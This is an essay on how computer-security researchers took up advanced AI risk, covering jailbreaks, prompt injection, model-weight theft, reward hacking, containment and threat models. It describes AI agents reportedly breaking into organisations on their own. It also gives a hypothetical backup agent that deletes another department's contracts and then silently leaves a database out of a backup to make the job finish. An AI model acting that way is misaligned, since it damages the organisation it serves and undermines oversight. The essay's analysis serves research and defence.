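Song also co-wrote a later expert warning, published ahead of an AI safety summit, according to the University of Oxford's *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*. The university groups some of the AI researchers who co-wrote it by specialism, and lists only Song under AI security and privacy.

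## Security researchers who took up advanced AI

Roman Yampolskiy, Bruce Schneier and Dawn Song signed the 2023 extinction statement, but they came to advanced AI from different parts of computer security. Yampolskiy had studied hostile software and thought AI might wipe out humanity. Schneier, who writes about how people exploit systems of every kind, announced within days of signing that he didn't expect extinction. Song was one of the academics who attack machine-learning systems to find their weaknesses. Others became involved by trying to stop thieves from copying AI models.

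### Yampolskiy and malevolent AI

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, was one of the first security researchers to take up advanced AI. In *Fighting malevolent AI* (Yampolskiy, 2016), he explained that his background was in computer security and that he was applying its techniques to intelligent machines. He estimated that about 100 of the world's roughly 10,000 AI researchers were fully occupied with how general-purpose AI systems might fail. He thought only about a dozen of them had formal training in the relevant fields, including cryptography, network security, ethics and psychology. If these rough figures are close to right, AI safety in 2016 was short of nearly every kind of expert, including security experts.

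Yampolskiy mainly argued that researchers should study malevolent AI the way security researchers study malware. When someone finds a flaw in a mail program, they commonly publish how to exploit it and how to protect against it. Attackers can read this, but so can the company that has to fix the program and the administrators who run it. Yampolskiy believed that this exchange had kept attackers and defenders in balance, and he saw nothing like it in AI. Researchers had published hundreds of proposals for building safe machines, but as far as he knew, he and his co-author Federico Pistono were the first to publish on how someone might design a malevolent one.

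He thought a dangerous AI was more likely to result from engineering mistakes, the influence of its surroundings or deliberate design than from a machine becoming self-aware and rebelling, which he considered perhaps the least likely cause. Deliberate design worried him most, because someone who wanted to build a harmful system could include all the other faults on purpose. His list of suspects included armies, governments, corporations, criminals, doomsday cults, and AI safety researchers who might build something dangerous to justify their funding.

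Yampolskiy considered the possibility of extinction but kept human adversaries in his analysis. A security professional would have recognized most of these adversaries, though not advanced AI as their weapon.

One weakness of the comparison with malware is that malware researchers have malware to examine. Cohen wrote viruses and timed them on real computers. In 2016 nobody had a malevolent general AI to study, so Yampolskiy and Pistono could only reason about what one might be like. Publishing an exploit is also useful largely because someone can then fix the flaw, and it is hard to see what the equivalent fix would be for a hostile superintelligence. Yampolskiy answered that knowing the likely culprits and methods would give researchers time to develop safeguards.

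As one safeguard, he proposed containing a dangerous AI much as defenders contain self-replicating viruses. Cohen doubted that people would put up with isolation, and the same doubt applies to AI agents, which are useful largely because their owners connect them to email, files and the web.

Yampolskiy has since become more pessimistic. He is now known for arguing that people may never be able to keep a superintelligent system under control, in which case containment would only delay a loss of control.

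### Schneier and the hacking of rules

Schneier has published his opinion of AI at almost every stage, so readers can follow how it changed. In his 2018 book *Click Here to Kill Everybody*, he wrote that he was "less worried about AI" than about other technologies, and that fear of it reflected society more than it predicted the future. He gave two reasons, which he quoted at length in a June 2023 blog post, *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*. First, most of the security risks already existed in simpler technology. A criminal who could take over a driverless car could probably also take over an internet-connected car with a driver. Second, he expected plenty of warning. He cited the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had joked that before anyone built truly dangerous machines there would be somewhat less belligerent ones, and before those, merely annoying ones.

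Schneier did take some risks from AI seriously. He worried about machines that act directly on the physical world, and about class breaks, in which one flaw gives an attacker control of every device of the same type.

In 2021 Bruce Schneier began writing about AI systems as hackers, an idea he developed in his book *A Hacker's Mind*. He uses "hack" broadly, to mean exploiting a system's rules to defeat its purpose without breaking them. An accountant who finds a tax loophole has hacked the tax code, and people have also hacked frequent-flyer schemes and the rules of sports. He expected AI systems to do the same to financial, political and social systems, faster than people could and in ways that would not occur to them.

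Harvard Magazine's *Prepare for AI Hackers* recounts his example of a programmer who wanted his robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into things. The programmer trained it not to set off its bumper sensors, which were on the front. The vacuum learned to drive backwards, which was what the training rewarded, but it could still hit the furniture.

Schneier distinguished between an AI that somebody tells to find loopholes, for instance in the world's tax laws, and one that finds a loophole nobody wanted while trying to do its job. The second troubled him more, because it might go unnoticed. The second case is misalignment as defined earlier, though Schneier reached it by thinking about loopholes. He also worried because a legislature may take years to close a loophole, whereas a software company can fix a flaw soon after learning of it. This concern does not depend on very intelligent machines.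 He hoped that AI could help by searching new laws for loopholes before they took effect.

By then he had also become less confident that there would be a warning. He pointed to the board game Go, which most experts had thought AI would never master until a DeepMind program beat the world's best player. He told Harvard Magazine that AI is "discontinuous" and does not improve along a predictable line. That is hard to reconcile with Brooks's view that machines would become more unpleasant step by step.

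### A signature and a partial retraction

In April 2023 Schneier told the RSA Conference, a large gathering of the security industry, that humanity was becoming too powerful for its systems of government, and he mentioned AI alongside synthetic biology and nuclear weapons. In May he signed the Center for AI Safety's statement. "I actually don't think that AI poses a risk to human extinction," he explained on his blog on 1 June. He thought it posed a risk similar to pandemics and nuclear war, which deserved serious attention but not panic. He had read the statement as asking for as much effort on AI as on future pandemics, which he called "a really low bar", and he concluded that he should learn not to sign group statements.

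Schneier's retraction was only partial. He took back the word "extinction" but kept the comparison to nuclear war, and his name was still on the list in October 2024. A nuclear war could kill hundreds of millions of people and leave others alive, so it is consistent to rank AI with nuclear war while denying that AI will end the species. It is therefore a mistake to read his signature as support for the extinction claim or his blog post as complacency.

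He also agreed with Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, who wrote a response to the statement. They thought most signatories believed runaway AI was some way off and would need a significant scientific advance. If so, they argued, more urgent harms should get more weight.

### The "singularity event" essay

In October 2025 Schneier published *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* with Heather Adkins, a security executive at Google, and Gadi Evron, a security entrepreneur. They wrote that AI agents were getting better at every stage of a cyberattack, faster than most had expected. That June, the AI company XBOW had reached the top of the US rankings on HackerOne, a service through which outsiders report flaws to companies, after submitting more than 1,000 new vulnerabilities in a few months. In August, Anthropic had reported that a criminal used its model Claude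 to break into networks, collect passwords, choose which data to steal and decide how much money to demand.

Schneier, Adkins and Evron argued that AI threatens defenders' long-standing assumption that they will have time to patch a system after a vulnerability becomes known. A company that installs patches once a month is safe only if attackers need longer than that to turn a published flaw into a working attack. If an agent can do it in hours, or find new flaws in the middle of a break-in, the monthly schedule offers little protection. Agents could have this effect without being better than the best human hackers if they were faster, worked on more targets at once, covered a wider range of tasks or used more sophisticated methods. The three researchers expected agents to do all four eventually, and described the possible result as "a singularity event for cyber attackers".

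Schneier and his co-authors used "singularity" to describe a point at which the balance between attack and defence shifts completely. In writing about AI, the word usually refers to machines that improve themselves beyond human understanding or control. In their examples, people direct the attacks or use the tools, and they fear that an agent could carry out a criminal's whole plan on command.

They were less gloomy about defence than the phrase suggests, and sketched four overlapping stages in how it could develop. First, AI makes individual vulnerability researchers more productive. Next, organisations make the search for flaws a routine operation, which the essay calls VulnOps. Software makers then build automatic discovery and repair into their development process to fix flaws before release. Finally, customers' own AI agents find and patch flaws in the software they run, without waiting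 for the company that sold it.

That last stage, the "self-healing network", would give AI agents permission to rewrite software in use. Schneier, Adkins and Evron ask whether such patches would be correct and compatible, and who would be liable for them. They don't ask what would happen if an agent pursued the wrong goal, though an agent that can rewrite a company's software could do a great deal of harm. This defence against criminals who use AI could therefore increase the danger from AI acting on its own. They end by admitting that all their forecasts are speculation.

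### What Schneier endorsed

Schneier also endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which argues that building superhuman AI would kill everyone. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has long warned about such AI. The endorsement surprised some readers, given his 2023 post.

He called the book "sober but highly readable" and referred to "the very real risks of AI". He said both sceptics and believers needed to understand its arguments and work towards a future in which AI does more good than harm. He didn't say that the arguments were correct or that AI would kill anyone. Others went further. MIRI's *New Endorsements for "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* also quotes Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House arms control official, who found the book a compelling case that superhuman AI would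 almost certainly annihilate humanity.

Suzanne Spaulding, who once led what is now the US government's main cybersecurity agency, was as careful as Schneier. She considered the issue incredibly serious but told readers that they didn't have to agree with the book's predictions. The website that Yudkowsky and Soares use to promote the book carries shorter versions of both endorsements, without Schneier's sentence addressed to sceptics and believers or Spaulding's remark about the predictions. Publishers often trim endorsements, but a reader who saw only the short versions could easily think the book had persuaded both of them.

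### What changed in Schneier's view

Schneier gave his most recent position in a keynote at DEF CON, the hacker convention, in August 2026, the month after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The published version, *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World* (Schneier, 2026), divides the subject into attacks on AI systems, attacks by people who use AI as a tool, and break-ins that AIs carry out by themselves, "not even maliciously". Schneier thought the last two mattered more than the first, and that the third was the weirdest and potentially the most destabilising. He added that none of this required a major breakthrough in AI.

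His estimate of what AI can do has changed a great deal. In 2018 he saw mostly old risks in new machines. A few years later he described AI hackers as science fiction, though "not stupid science fiction". In 2025 he listed real attacks, and in 2026 he said he was increasingly seeing AIs hack on their own. He has moved from the first two kinds of threat in this subject to the third, and few security experts have done so as publicly.

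He has shown no comparable shift in his view of extinction. The 2025 essay doesn't mention it and his endorsement of the book avoids it, so his 2023 denial is still his clearest statement on the question. The title of the 2026 essay suggests why he might not need to revise that view. If AI can do enormous damage by finding loopholes while trying to be helpful, the case for acting doesn't depend on machines turning against humanity.

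In 2018, Schneier expected to see new risks coming, and events have arguably proved him right. The warnings arrived before any catastrophe, but they arrived quickly, and they help only if somebody has time to act on them.

### Attacking machine-learning systems

Adversarial machine learning, the study of how machine-learning systems can be deceived, corrupted or made to leak data, gave other researchers a more technical route into work on advanced AI. In a typical early experiment, a researcher altered an image too slightly for a person to notice, and a program that had recognised it correctly then misidentified it. When companies began training language models to refuse dangerous requests, the same researchers looked for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to ignore that training. Their methods had changed little, but they were now testing whether alignment holds up when someone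 attacks it.

Nicholas Carlini, one of the best-known researchers in this field, has written papers with colleagues on extracting private training data from language models and on getting aligned models to misbehave. Another, *Stealing part of a production language model*, is about stealing a model through the interface that ordinary customers use. This work bears directly on whether companies can rely on their safeguards. It doesn't show whether Carlini expects loss of control, since someone worried only about human attackers could do the same work.

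*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) made the fullest argument for combining the two fields. Its 25 authors, most of them at universities, included Song, Narayanan and Prateek Mittal, a security researcher at Princeton. One concern was that people meant different things by "safety". Academics might campaign for a law on "AI safety" assuming that it would cover attacks, while the officials drafting it could take safety to mean preventing accidents and leave attackers out. Similarly, the US National Science Foundation's programme on safe learning systems had already excluded work on securing them against adversaries, which DARPA was funding separately.

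Qi and colleagues also thought jailbreaks were worth studying while the results were fairly harmless, since the same weakness would matter more in a more capable model. When a researcher tricks a chatbot into explaining how to build a bomb, critics reply that the instructions are too naive to be any use. They may be right, but a security researcher would still count the trick as a failure, because the model was supposed to refuse and an attacker made it comply. Reporting a weakness before it leads to harm is probably the most useful habit that security researchers brought with them.

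Training a model to refuse harmful requests reduces accidental harm to ordinary users, even if a determined attacker can get round it. Qi and colleagues therefore disagreed with people who conclude from successful jailbreaks that safety training is worthless, and they recommended judging a safeguard separately for each purpose.

Their main reason for linking security and safety was that safety often depends on security. For example, an attacker can corrupt the data a model learns from, causing the model to behave abnormally and hurt people who had nothing to do with the attack. This is persuasive, but it relies on there being an attacker. The paper lists uncontrolled rogue AI among the long-term concerns of safety research, yet someone who thought it would never happen could still accept nearly all of the argument.

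### Narayanan's case for other priorities

Narayanan, for one, had already argued for putting other risks first. He is a Princeton computer scientist who first became known for showing that supposedly anonymous data could be traced back to individuals. In 2023 he wrote the response to the extinction statement with Lazar and Howard, and Schneier agreed with them. A year later he and Song, who had signed the statement, were co-authors of the paper on safety and security. They evidently agreed on what to do about attacks on AI, even though they didn't agree on how much attention extinction deserved.

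The three argued that existing AI systems, and plausible extensions of them, were already causing concentrated harm and were sure to worsen inequality. In the hands of power-hungry governments and unscrupulous companies, those systems would also undermine people's freedom. The three didn't claim that runaway AI was impossible. But if it depends on a scientific advance that nobody can anticipate, it makes sense to deal with existing harms first.

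The strength of this argument depends on how long preparation takes. If a danger is 20 years away, there is little reason to hurry a defence that takes five years to build, but work on one that takes 25 years should already have started. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan could reply that nobody knows how to build a defence against a machine that depends on an unknown discovery, and that money spent on present harms at least has results people can check. That reply was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because AI agents have since broken into real organisations without such a discovery, although these break-ins fall far short of the runaway AI the three had in mind.

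Narayanan has since developed his position with Sayash Kapoor, also of Princeton. They argue that AI is best seen as a normal technology whose effects will spread through society over decades, leaving time to adapt. His work counts as engagement in the sense used here because he has studied how AI systems fail, helped write a plan for making them safer and given reasons for doubting the worst forecasts.

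### Nevo and the theft of models

Sella Nevo took a less direct route. According to *Safeguarding the Future in the AI Era* (2026), an interview published by his employer, the research organisation RAND, he led a team at Google that used machine learning to forecast floods and tackle other humanitarian problems. He is also an expert in information security, and now directs RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology. He says his main motivation came from taking part, at 13, in a programme for lonely Holocaust survivors, and that he has tried ever since to ask himself how he could do something that matters. He therefore seems to have chosen to work on AI because he thought it important, rather than because he came across it in a security job.

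Sella Nevo is best known for leading a study of how to protect model weights. He explained why they need protection to Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. An AI company has two main ways to stop customers from misusing a model: training it to refuse certain requests and monitoring what people ask. Someone who steals the weights can get around both. They can run the model on their own computers, where the company can't monitor it, and fine-tune it, or train it a little further, until it no longer refuses.

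Stealing a model also saves money, because the thief pays to run it but not to train it. Nevo cited an estimate that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train, whereas running a language model usually cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens, the fragments of words that models process. At that price, $78 million would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens.

Nevo gave a calculation to show why trusting employees is not enough. Suppose a company lets 50 employees read the weights and is 98% sure of each one. If their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one of them leaks the weights is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. The 98% is only an illustration, and the result is sensitive to it. At 99.9% per employee, the chance of a leak falls to about 5%. Cutting the number of people with access reduces the risk in both cases, which is why the study recommends interfaces that let staff use a model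 without being able to copy it.

Nevo and his co-authors interviewed 32 experts for the study (RAND, 2024), 22 of whom specialised in information security or insider threats. Eight of the 22 were senior security staff at leading AI companies. The acknowledgements list Vijay Bolina, Google DeepMind's CISO and another signatory of the extinction statement, alongside Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving, both known for their work on AI alignment. Few documents from that period name people from both professions. Not everyone consulted supported every conclusion, and the study covers only the theft or copying of weights, not what a model might do by itself.

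The researchers compiled 38 methods of attack, from bribing employees to exploiting unknown flaws, and estimated which attackers could use each one. For most methods, they required evidence that the method had worked in a real attack on a computer system, though they made exceptions for newer methods that most experts considered likely. They then described five levels of security, with 167 recommended measures. A company at the first level can keep out amateurs. One at the third can resist most criminals, and one at the fifth should be able to withstand a top-priority operation by a state such as China.

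The levels have given companies and officials a common vocabulary. RAND claims that many leading AI companies now use Nevo's work as a standard, and the speaker in *Security*, a talk about data centres and model weights, assumed that most of the audience had read the study. In February 2025 Nevo gave a talk called *The AI Security Landscape* with Dan Lahav, a co-author of the study and head of Pattern Labs, now called Irregular. But Nevo complained in the talk that companies had not sufficiently addressed many of the study's warnings. Meta, for example, had just announced a critical flaw in software for running its Llama models. The flaw could let an outsider run malicious code on the server that held the weights.

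Lahav summarized the argument in the same talk by saying that "you can't be safe if you're not secure." His company sells security to AI developers, so he benefits if they believe this. But Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and says he is no security expert, reached the same conclusion. In 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025), he said that a thief could retrain a stolen model to remove whatever the company had done to make it "nice". His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that even the greatest security effort in history might only raise the cost of a theft to a billion dollars, which a large state could easily afford. Karnofsky answered that difficult operations often fail, and that a delay of a few months could matter a great deal if the company used the time to build a better system.

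The argument shows that security is necessary for safety, but not that it is sufficient. A company could keep every spy away from a misaligned model, and the model would still be misaligned. Some of the same security measures might help even then, since an interface that stops an employee from copying the weights could also stop an AI agent. Lahav includes such containment in his definition of AI security. Nevo has emphasized the threat from people. In 2024 he told Rodriguez and Harris that he was most concerned about someone abusing a stolen model "to do something terrible", and he singled out biological weapons.

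Nevo's emphasis was much the same in July 2026, when he told RAND that cyberattacks were the most imminent risk from AI, though not the worst. He mentioned that a leading AI model had just hacked an outside company by itself, in pursuit of its own goals, and concluded that cybercriminals around the world might eventually have the same abilities. That worry is reasonable, but he drew it from a case in which no criminal was involved.

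### What the routes have in common

Each of these researchers started from something security professionals already understood. Yampolskiy compared dangerous AI to malware, and Schneier compared it to someone looking for loopholes. Qi and colleagues treated a jailbreak as a broken security control, and Nevo treated a model as a valuable secret that spies would try to steal. None of them had to begin with a theory of superintelligence, which suggests that a familiar problem may interest security experts in advanced AI more easily than a warning about extinction.

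The security problems these researchers already knew also seem to affect which AI risks they focus on. Nevo and Qi and colleagues write mostly about human adversaries, and Yampolskiy put them at the top of his list in 2016. Schneier is the main exception. His idea of a hack never required an attacker, because a system can exploit a loophole without anyone intending it to, and he now thinks AIs that act on their own may be the most destabilising part of the subject.

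These researchers' opinions on extinction don't follow from how much they know about security or how seriously they take AI. Yampolskiy fears it, Schneier has said he doesn't expect it, and Narayanan thinks other harms deserve more weight. If more security experts studied the question, some might become alarmed and others reassured.

They also had unusual freedom to choose what to work on. Yampolskiy, Song and Narayanan are university professors, Schneier lectures at Harvard and writes for a living, and Nevo works at a research institute. People with operational jobs, such as Adkins and the security staff whom Nevo's team interviewed, also contributed, but mostly by writing about or advising on attacks by people. Somebody who defends a hospital's network full-time may find Schneier's argument convincing but have no time to act on it.

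## Why a threat model built for human attackers fits AI poorly

Most of the security researchers who took up advanced AI continued to focus on human attackers, partly because their profession plans its work around threat models. A threat model starts from an adversary, so the rest of the method is harder to use when an AI agent causes harm that nobody wanted.

### How a threat model works

A security team that wants to protect a company's payroll starts with the asset, the file that lists employees' bank accounts. It then names an adversary, perhaps a criminal who wants to redirect salaries, and estimates what that person can do. The criminal can probably write convincing emails and buy stolen passwords, but probably can't find an unknown flaw in the bank's software. From this the team works out the likely routes of attack, like tricking a payroll clerk into giving up a password. Finally,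 it chooses defences, such as requiring a second person to approve any change of account.

Picturing a specific adversary helps a security team decide which failures to ignore. A payroll system can fail in too many ways to guard against them all. A criminal who wants money won't scramble the order of employees' names, won't spend more on an attack than it could earn, and may be deterred by the risk of prison. Even the Morris worm had an author whose motives investigators could ask about.

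Without an adversary, the team needs another way to shorten the list. Engineers who deal with accidents usually rank them by how often they happen. Qi and colleagues explain that this works because accidental faults stay fairly stable over time, so past records give reasonable estimates. Ranking by frequency doesn't work against attackers. If a system handles 10,000 requests a day and one request in a million triggers a certain fault, the fault will occur by chance about once every 100 days. An attacker who knows about it can trigger it on every request.

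Qi and colleagues describe planning for accidents and planning for attacks as different mathematical problems. Let d be a design and L the resulting loss. Planning for accidents means finding the design with the lowest average loss over the situations s the system will normally meet, min_d E[L(d, s)]. Planning for attacks means finding the design with the lowest loss under the attack a that damages it most, min_d max_a L(d, a).

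An AI agent looks for actions that will complete its task, and it may repeatedly find a harmful one that chance would almost never produce. A model of random failure therefore fits it poorly. A model of a human attacker also fits poorly, because the agent isn't trying to maximise the company's losses, and a team that assumed it was would hardly let it do anything useful.

### Two definitions of safety and security

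Lin and colleagues distinguish AI safety from AI security by intent. By their definition, a safe system avoids causing unintended harm to people, environments or institutions, even when its inputs, goals or training data are uncertain. A secure system withstands intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message, and noise on the line is a safety problem while an eavesdropper is a security problem.

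Qi and colleagues distinguish safety from security first by what needs protection. Safety means preventing harm that a system might do to the world around it, and security means protecting the system itself from malicious outsiders. The second difference is intent. They observe that security researchers, unlike safety researchers, usually assume an attacker, though safety researchers increasingly have to consider attackers too.

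The definitions differ when a criminal gets a chatbot to write disinformation. Lin and colleagues classify preventing this misuse as security, because somebody meant to do harm. Qi and colleagues treat the harm to the public as a safety matter and bypassing the chatbot's guardrails as a security matter.

Both papers treat an AI system that pursues the wrong objective as a safety problem. Lin and colleagues write that the "adversary" in safety cases is often complexity or uncertainty. Qi and colleagues use the heading "controllable autonomy" for agents that escape human control. In 2024, two years before the intrusions by AI agents, they called the risks "inherently speculative and futuristic".

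Misalignment can be a security team's job, even though a security professional could reasonably conclude from either paper that it isn't. Both papers define the safety and security of an AI system, whereas a company's security team protects a whole network in which an AI agent may be only one component. If an agent wipes a database, the company's data loses its integrity and availability, which security teams are there to protect, along with confidentiality. The team has an incident to deal with, even if AI researchers would call it a safety failure.

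Qi and colleagues cite researchers who treat many security problems as part of AI safety, and a definition from the security community that makes AI safety part of AI security. They also point out that Chinese and Russian each have a single word for "safety" and "security".

Whether a risk is called "safety" or "security" can affect whether anyone addresses it. US rules already required medical device manufacturers to manage safety risks, but in 2014 the Food and Drug Administration had to issue separate guidance to ensure that they considered cybersecurity. Qi and colleagues also searched a technical report on one of Meta's Llama models and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, none of them in a discussion of AI security.

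### One agent, two diagnoses

Suppose a company puts an AI agent in charge of its nightly backups. The agent has its own account on the storage system, with the same permissions as the engineer who used to do the job. Last night's backup failed, so an employee asks the agent to make sure tonight's finishes. The agent finds the disk full and deletes an archive of the legal department's old contracts, and the backup finishes. The employee meant no harm, no outsider took part, and the agent's credentials were valid.

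A security investigator would find much of this familiar. The agent resembles an insider, someone who misuses legitimate access. Monitoring of the kind Denning proposed would probably flag a backup account that started deleting contracts. The agent also had excess privilege, because it needed to read the company's files and write copies of them, but not to delete another department's archive.

The investigator would also check for a confused deputy, a program that someone has tricked into using its authority on their behalf. Indirect prompt injection works this way, but here the investigator finds no planted instruction. The AI misused its authority without anyone tricking it into doing so.

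Given this diagnosis, the company could sensibly take away the agent's permission to delete other departments' files, require a person to approve anything irreversible, and keep deleted files for 30 days. Any one of these would probably have saved the contracts.

If the company does all this and the disk fills up again, the agent might instead leave the largest database out of the backup, which then finishes because everything else fits. The agent would have used only permissions it needs, since whoever runs backups has to be able to choose what goes into them. The access controls would have nothing to block, and the company might not notice the omission until it needed to recover the database.

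An alignment researcher would diagnose the same problem on both nights. The company wanted to be able to recover its data, but the agent was trying to complete a backup. Its training may have rewarded completed tasks and rarely penalised the damage done along the way. Qi and colleagues list two alignment failures that fit. A system can achieve its objective while causing harmful side effects, as the agent did when it deleted the contracts. It can also satisfy an objective in a way that defeats the purpose, as the agent did when it made the smaller backup, and as a robot would if it got rid of visible mess by disabling its own vision.

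The researcher would therefore want to change what counts as success. For example, someone could restore each backup on a spare machine and check that nothing was missing. The model's developer could also train it on cases where the right response is to stop and report that the disk is full. These measures might have prevented both failures, but training can't cover every situation, and the agent may behave differently in those it leaves out, so the company should still restrict the agent's permissions.

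The security team can change those permissions by the next morning, but it usually can't retrain a model that another company built. Either profession could have suggested the test restore, because careful administrators already test backups made by ordinary software.

### The security mindset

Some AI researchers think the most useful thing security can offer is a way of thinking. In *Inside the Twisted Mind of the Security Professional*, Schneier (2008) illustrated this security mindset with SmartWater, a liquid that carries an identifier linked to its owner. The owner paints it on valuables to prove whose they are. Schneier thought it would be a better idea to paint it on someone else's valuables and then call the police. He wrote that engineers think about how to make things work, while people with the security mindset think about how to make them fail. He believed this mindset was far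 harder to teach than cryptography or safecracking.

People with this mindset also worry about faults that seem harmless. *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, a post from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), gives the example of companies that sent automated emails from addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they didn't own. Someone registered the domain and began to receive the replies, which included bank statements and information about military bases in Iraq. The companies could have avoided this without foreseeing it, by not sending mail from a domain they didn't control.

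Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher whom Nevo's team consulted, has argued that alignment problems and security problems are largely the same, because an AI system that works in the real world has to stay stable when people attack it. He also expected that an adversary would probably deliberately cause any serious failure of advanced AI before it could happen naturally. If so, security researchers who study attacks on today's models are getting early practice with later alignment problems.

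MIRI goes further in Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, which compares designing a superhuman AI to designing a code that an intelligent opponent will try to break. A cryptographer needs a design that survives every attack an opponent can think of, which is harder to achieve and confirm than a bridge builder's goal of finding one design that stands up. MIRI concedes that the comparison is imperfect, because an AI "should not be an adversary" if everything goes right, but calls this "a large 'if'".

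Eliezer Yudkowsky's dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* explains why the comparison might hold even without an enemy. A program that accepts a kilobyte of input has roughly 10^2,400 possible inputs. If 10^100 of them make it misbehave, a random input has about one chance in 10^2,300 of being one of them, and testing a billion random inputs a second wouldn't find one before the end of the universe. Someone who understands the program might find one by looking for it. Yudkowsky argues that the search matters more than the hostility, since any process that selects strongly for a result can reach states that accidents never would. The backup agent, for example, was searching for disk space and had no intention of harming the legal department.

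Yudkowsky distinguishes the security mindset from "ordinary paranoia", imagining attacks and blocking them one by one. An ordinarily paranoid programmer hides the password file, or encrypts it and hides the key. A programmer with the security mindset doesn't want to depend on the file staying secret, so the system can instead store a hash of each password, a scrambled version that it can check a login against but can't turn back into the password. An intruder who reads the file still can't log in with what it contains.

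The same approach would improve the threat model for the backup agent. The team could ask what it is assuming instead of who might attack. It assumed that the agent would never delete files outside its task. If the team lists the actions the agent may take and blocks all others, it no longer needs that assumption, and it doesn't have to decide whether the agent has motives. The approach helps less with the incomplete backup, where the team wrongly assumed that a finished backup was complete.

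### Objections to the mindset

Critics reply that developers have no opponent when they train a model. A filter that stops 99% of new attacks is poor security, because attackers study it and before long it stops almost none. Developers train models with gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce a measured error and doesn't look for ways around their safety techniques. A technique that produces a well-behaved model 99% of the time should therefore keep doing so, which would make it close to a solution for alignment.

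They also point out that machine-learning systems tolerate changes that would ruin a cryptographic protocol. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of some models with little loss of performance, and doubling a model's size usually improves it. Experience with fragile systems may therefore make people too pessimistic about machine-learning systems.

Another complaint is that security experts have reason to list everything that could go wrong. They look foolish if they dismiss a flaw that later causes a disaster, but few people remember their warnings about flaws that never mattered. Hardly anyone publishes a list of things that went right, so readers who judge the danger from the number of reported failures will overestimate it.

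Defenders of the mindset accept that gradient descent isn't an adversary, but they worry that the model it produces could become one. Some critics agree that a misaligned model could. The two sides mainly disagree about how often training would produce such a model. Defenders think most objectives a developer might choose would lead to a misaligned AI, so developers need to look for flaws in an objective before they train on it. Critics think ordinary methods already produce models that generalise sensibly from what people ask for.

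Similar disagreements arise over whether developers can correct mistakes as they go. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has said that competent designers would include a way to add new terms to a system's objective when it behaved badly. The essay *Useful Does Not Mean Secure* objects that this assumes nothing powerful would exploit the gap between the objective and human values before someone closed it. Each position is reasonable for some systems. The company can correct its backup agent after it first loses an archive, but it might not get a second chance with a system that could do irreversible damage.

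The complaint about incentives points to a weakness in the security mindset, though it doesn't show that AI is safe. An expert who finds a flaw has shown that a failure is possible. That is often enough when there are attackers, because they will exploit the flaw if it is worth their while. When there is no attacker, someone also has to estimate how likely the failure is, and security training helps less with that than with finding ways an AI system could fail.

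Security researchers also doubt how well their methods carry over. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini introduced himself to alignment researchers as "a computer security person" and presented his field as a warning. By then, the field had produced about 9,000 papers on images altered to fool classifiers, but no satisfactory lasting defence. Carlini suggested that researchers may have made the problem too hard by assuming the attacker had full access to the model. His experience supports MIRI's view that worst-case problems are extremely difficult, but it also shows that a field can spend years on a threat model that may have been too demanding.

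### Six comparisons with cybersecurity

Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, tried to specify which lessons carry over from cybersecurity by comparing six AI safety problems with problems in that field. Three of the six involve attacks on language models. Prompt injection resembles memory corruption, because both systems fail to keep an outsider's data separate from their own instructions. Searching for jailbreaks resembles searching for unknown software flaws, which usually takes far fewer resources than defending against them. Developers add safety training after a model has learned most of what it knows, much as engineers added security to the internet late.

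The fourth comparison is between false information about internet routes and reward hacking, where a system scores well on a measure without doing what its designers wanted. The last two deal with loss of control. One is that malware may behave well under examination and badly afterwards, so a good test result can't guarantee that an AI model will behave well in use. The other is that developers of systems whose failure would be catastrophic should use formal methods, which provide mathematical guarantees about what a system will do.

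Williams-King and colleagues cite a 400,000-line NASA program as an example of more careful engineering. NASA spent about $30 million a year on it, and the program had about 0.01 bugs per 1,000 lines, or about four in total. At the usual professional rate of 15 to 50 bugs per 1,000 lines, the program would have had 6,000 to 20,000.

The comparisons with late security and with reward hacking both rely on the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which the internet's many separately owned networks use to tell each other where to send data. A network announces that it is the destination for a range of addresses. Its neighbours pass this on, each adding itself to the path, until distant networks have a route. If there are several routes, the shortest is used. BGP has no built-in way to check whether an announcement is true, so a network can claim a very short route to addresses it doesn't own and receive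 traffic meant for someone else. This can happen by mistake, and one error sent traffic between places in the United States through China.

Williams-King and colleagues say this weakness exists because the internet wasn't designed with security in mind. Redesigning it now would cost too much, so engineers add secure layers on top. They see safety training as a similar added layer. A developer first trains a model on a vast amount of text, then uses a much smaller set of examples to teach it what to refuse. The model can respond to many more inputs than those examples cover, so gaps remain.

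This explains the gaps well, but it may make them look harder to remove than they are. Changing BGP requires companies and governments around the world to cooperate, but a model usually has one developer, who could in principle train the next version differently, though at great expense.

In the comparison with reward hacking, the false route corresponds to the hack. Network operators want data to take a good path, but the protocol rewards whichever route looks shortest, so an operator with other aims can announce a false route that satisfies the rule but defeats its purpose. The security community's remedy is a version of BGP that uses cryptography to make route announcements harder to forge and false ones easier to trace. Williams-King and colleagues conclude that AI systems will probably also need some independent check on their solutions, or a way to remain uncertain about what people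 want and act cautiously.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, a network operator who hijacks traffic on purpose starts with a malicious goal, while a model may learn to hack its reward simply because training rewarded it. Accidental misrouting is a closer match, since a rule sends traffic the wrong way without anyone intending it. Second, cryptography can confirm who owns a block of addresses, which is a definite fact, but it's much harder to write a formal test for whether an agent has done what its user really wanted. Williams-King and colleagues acknowledge that human intentions are difficult to formalise.

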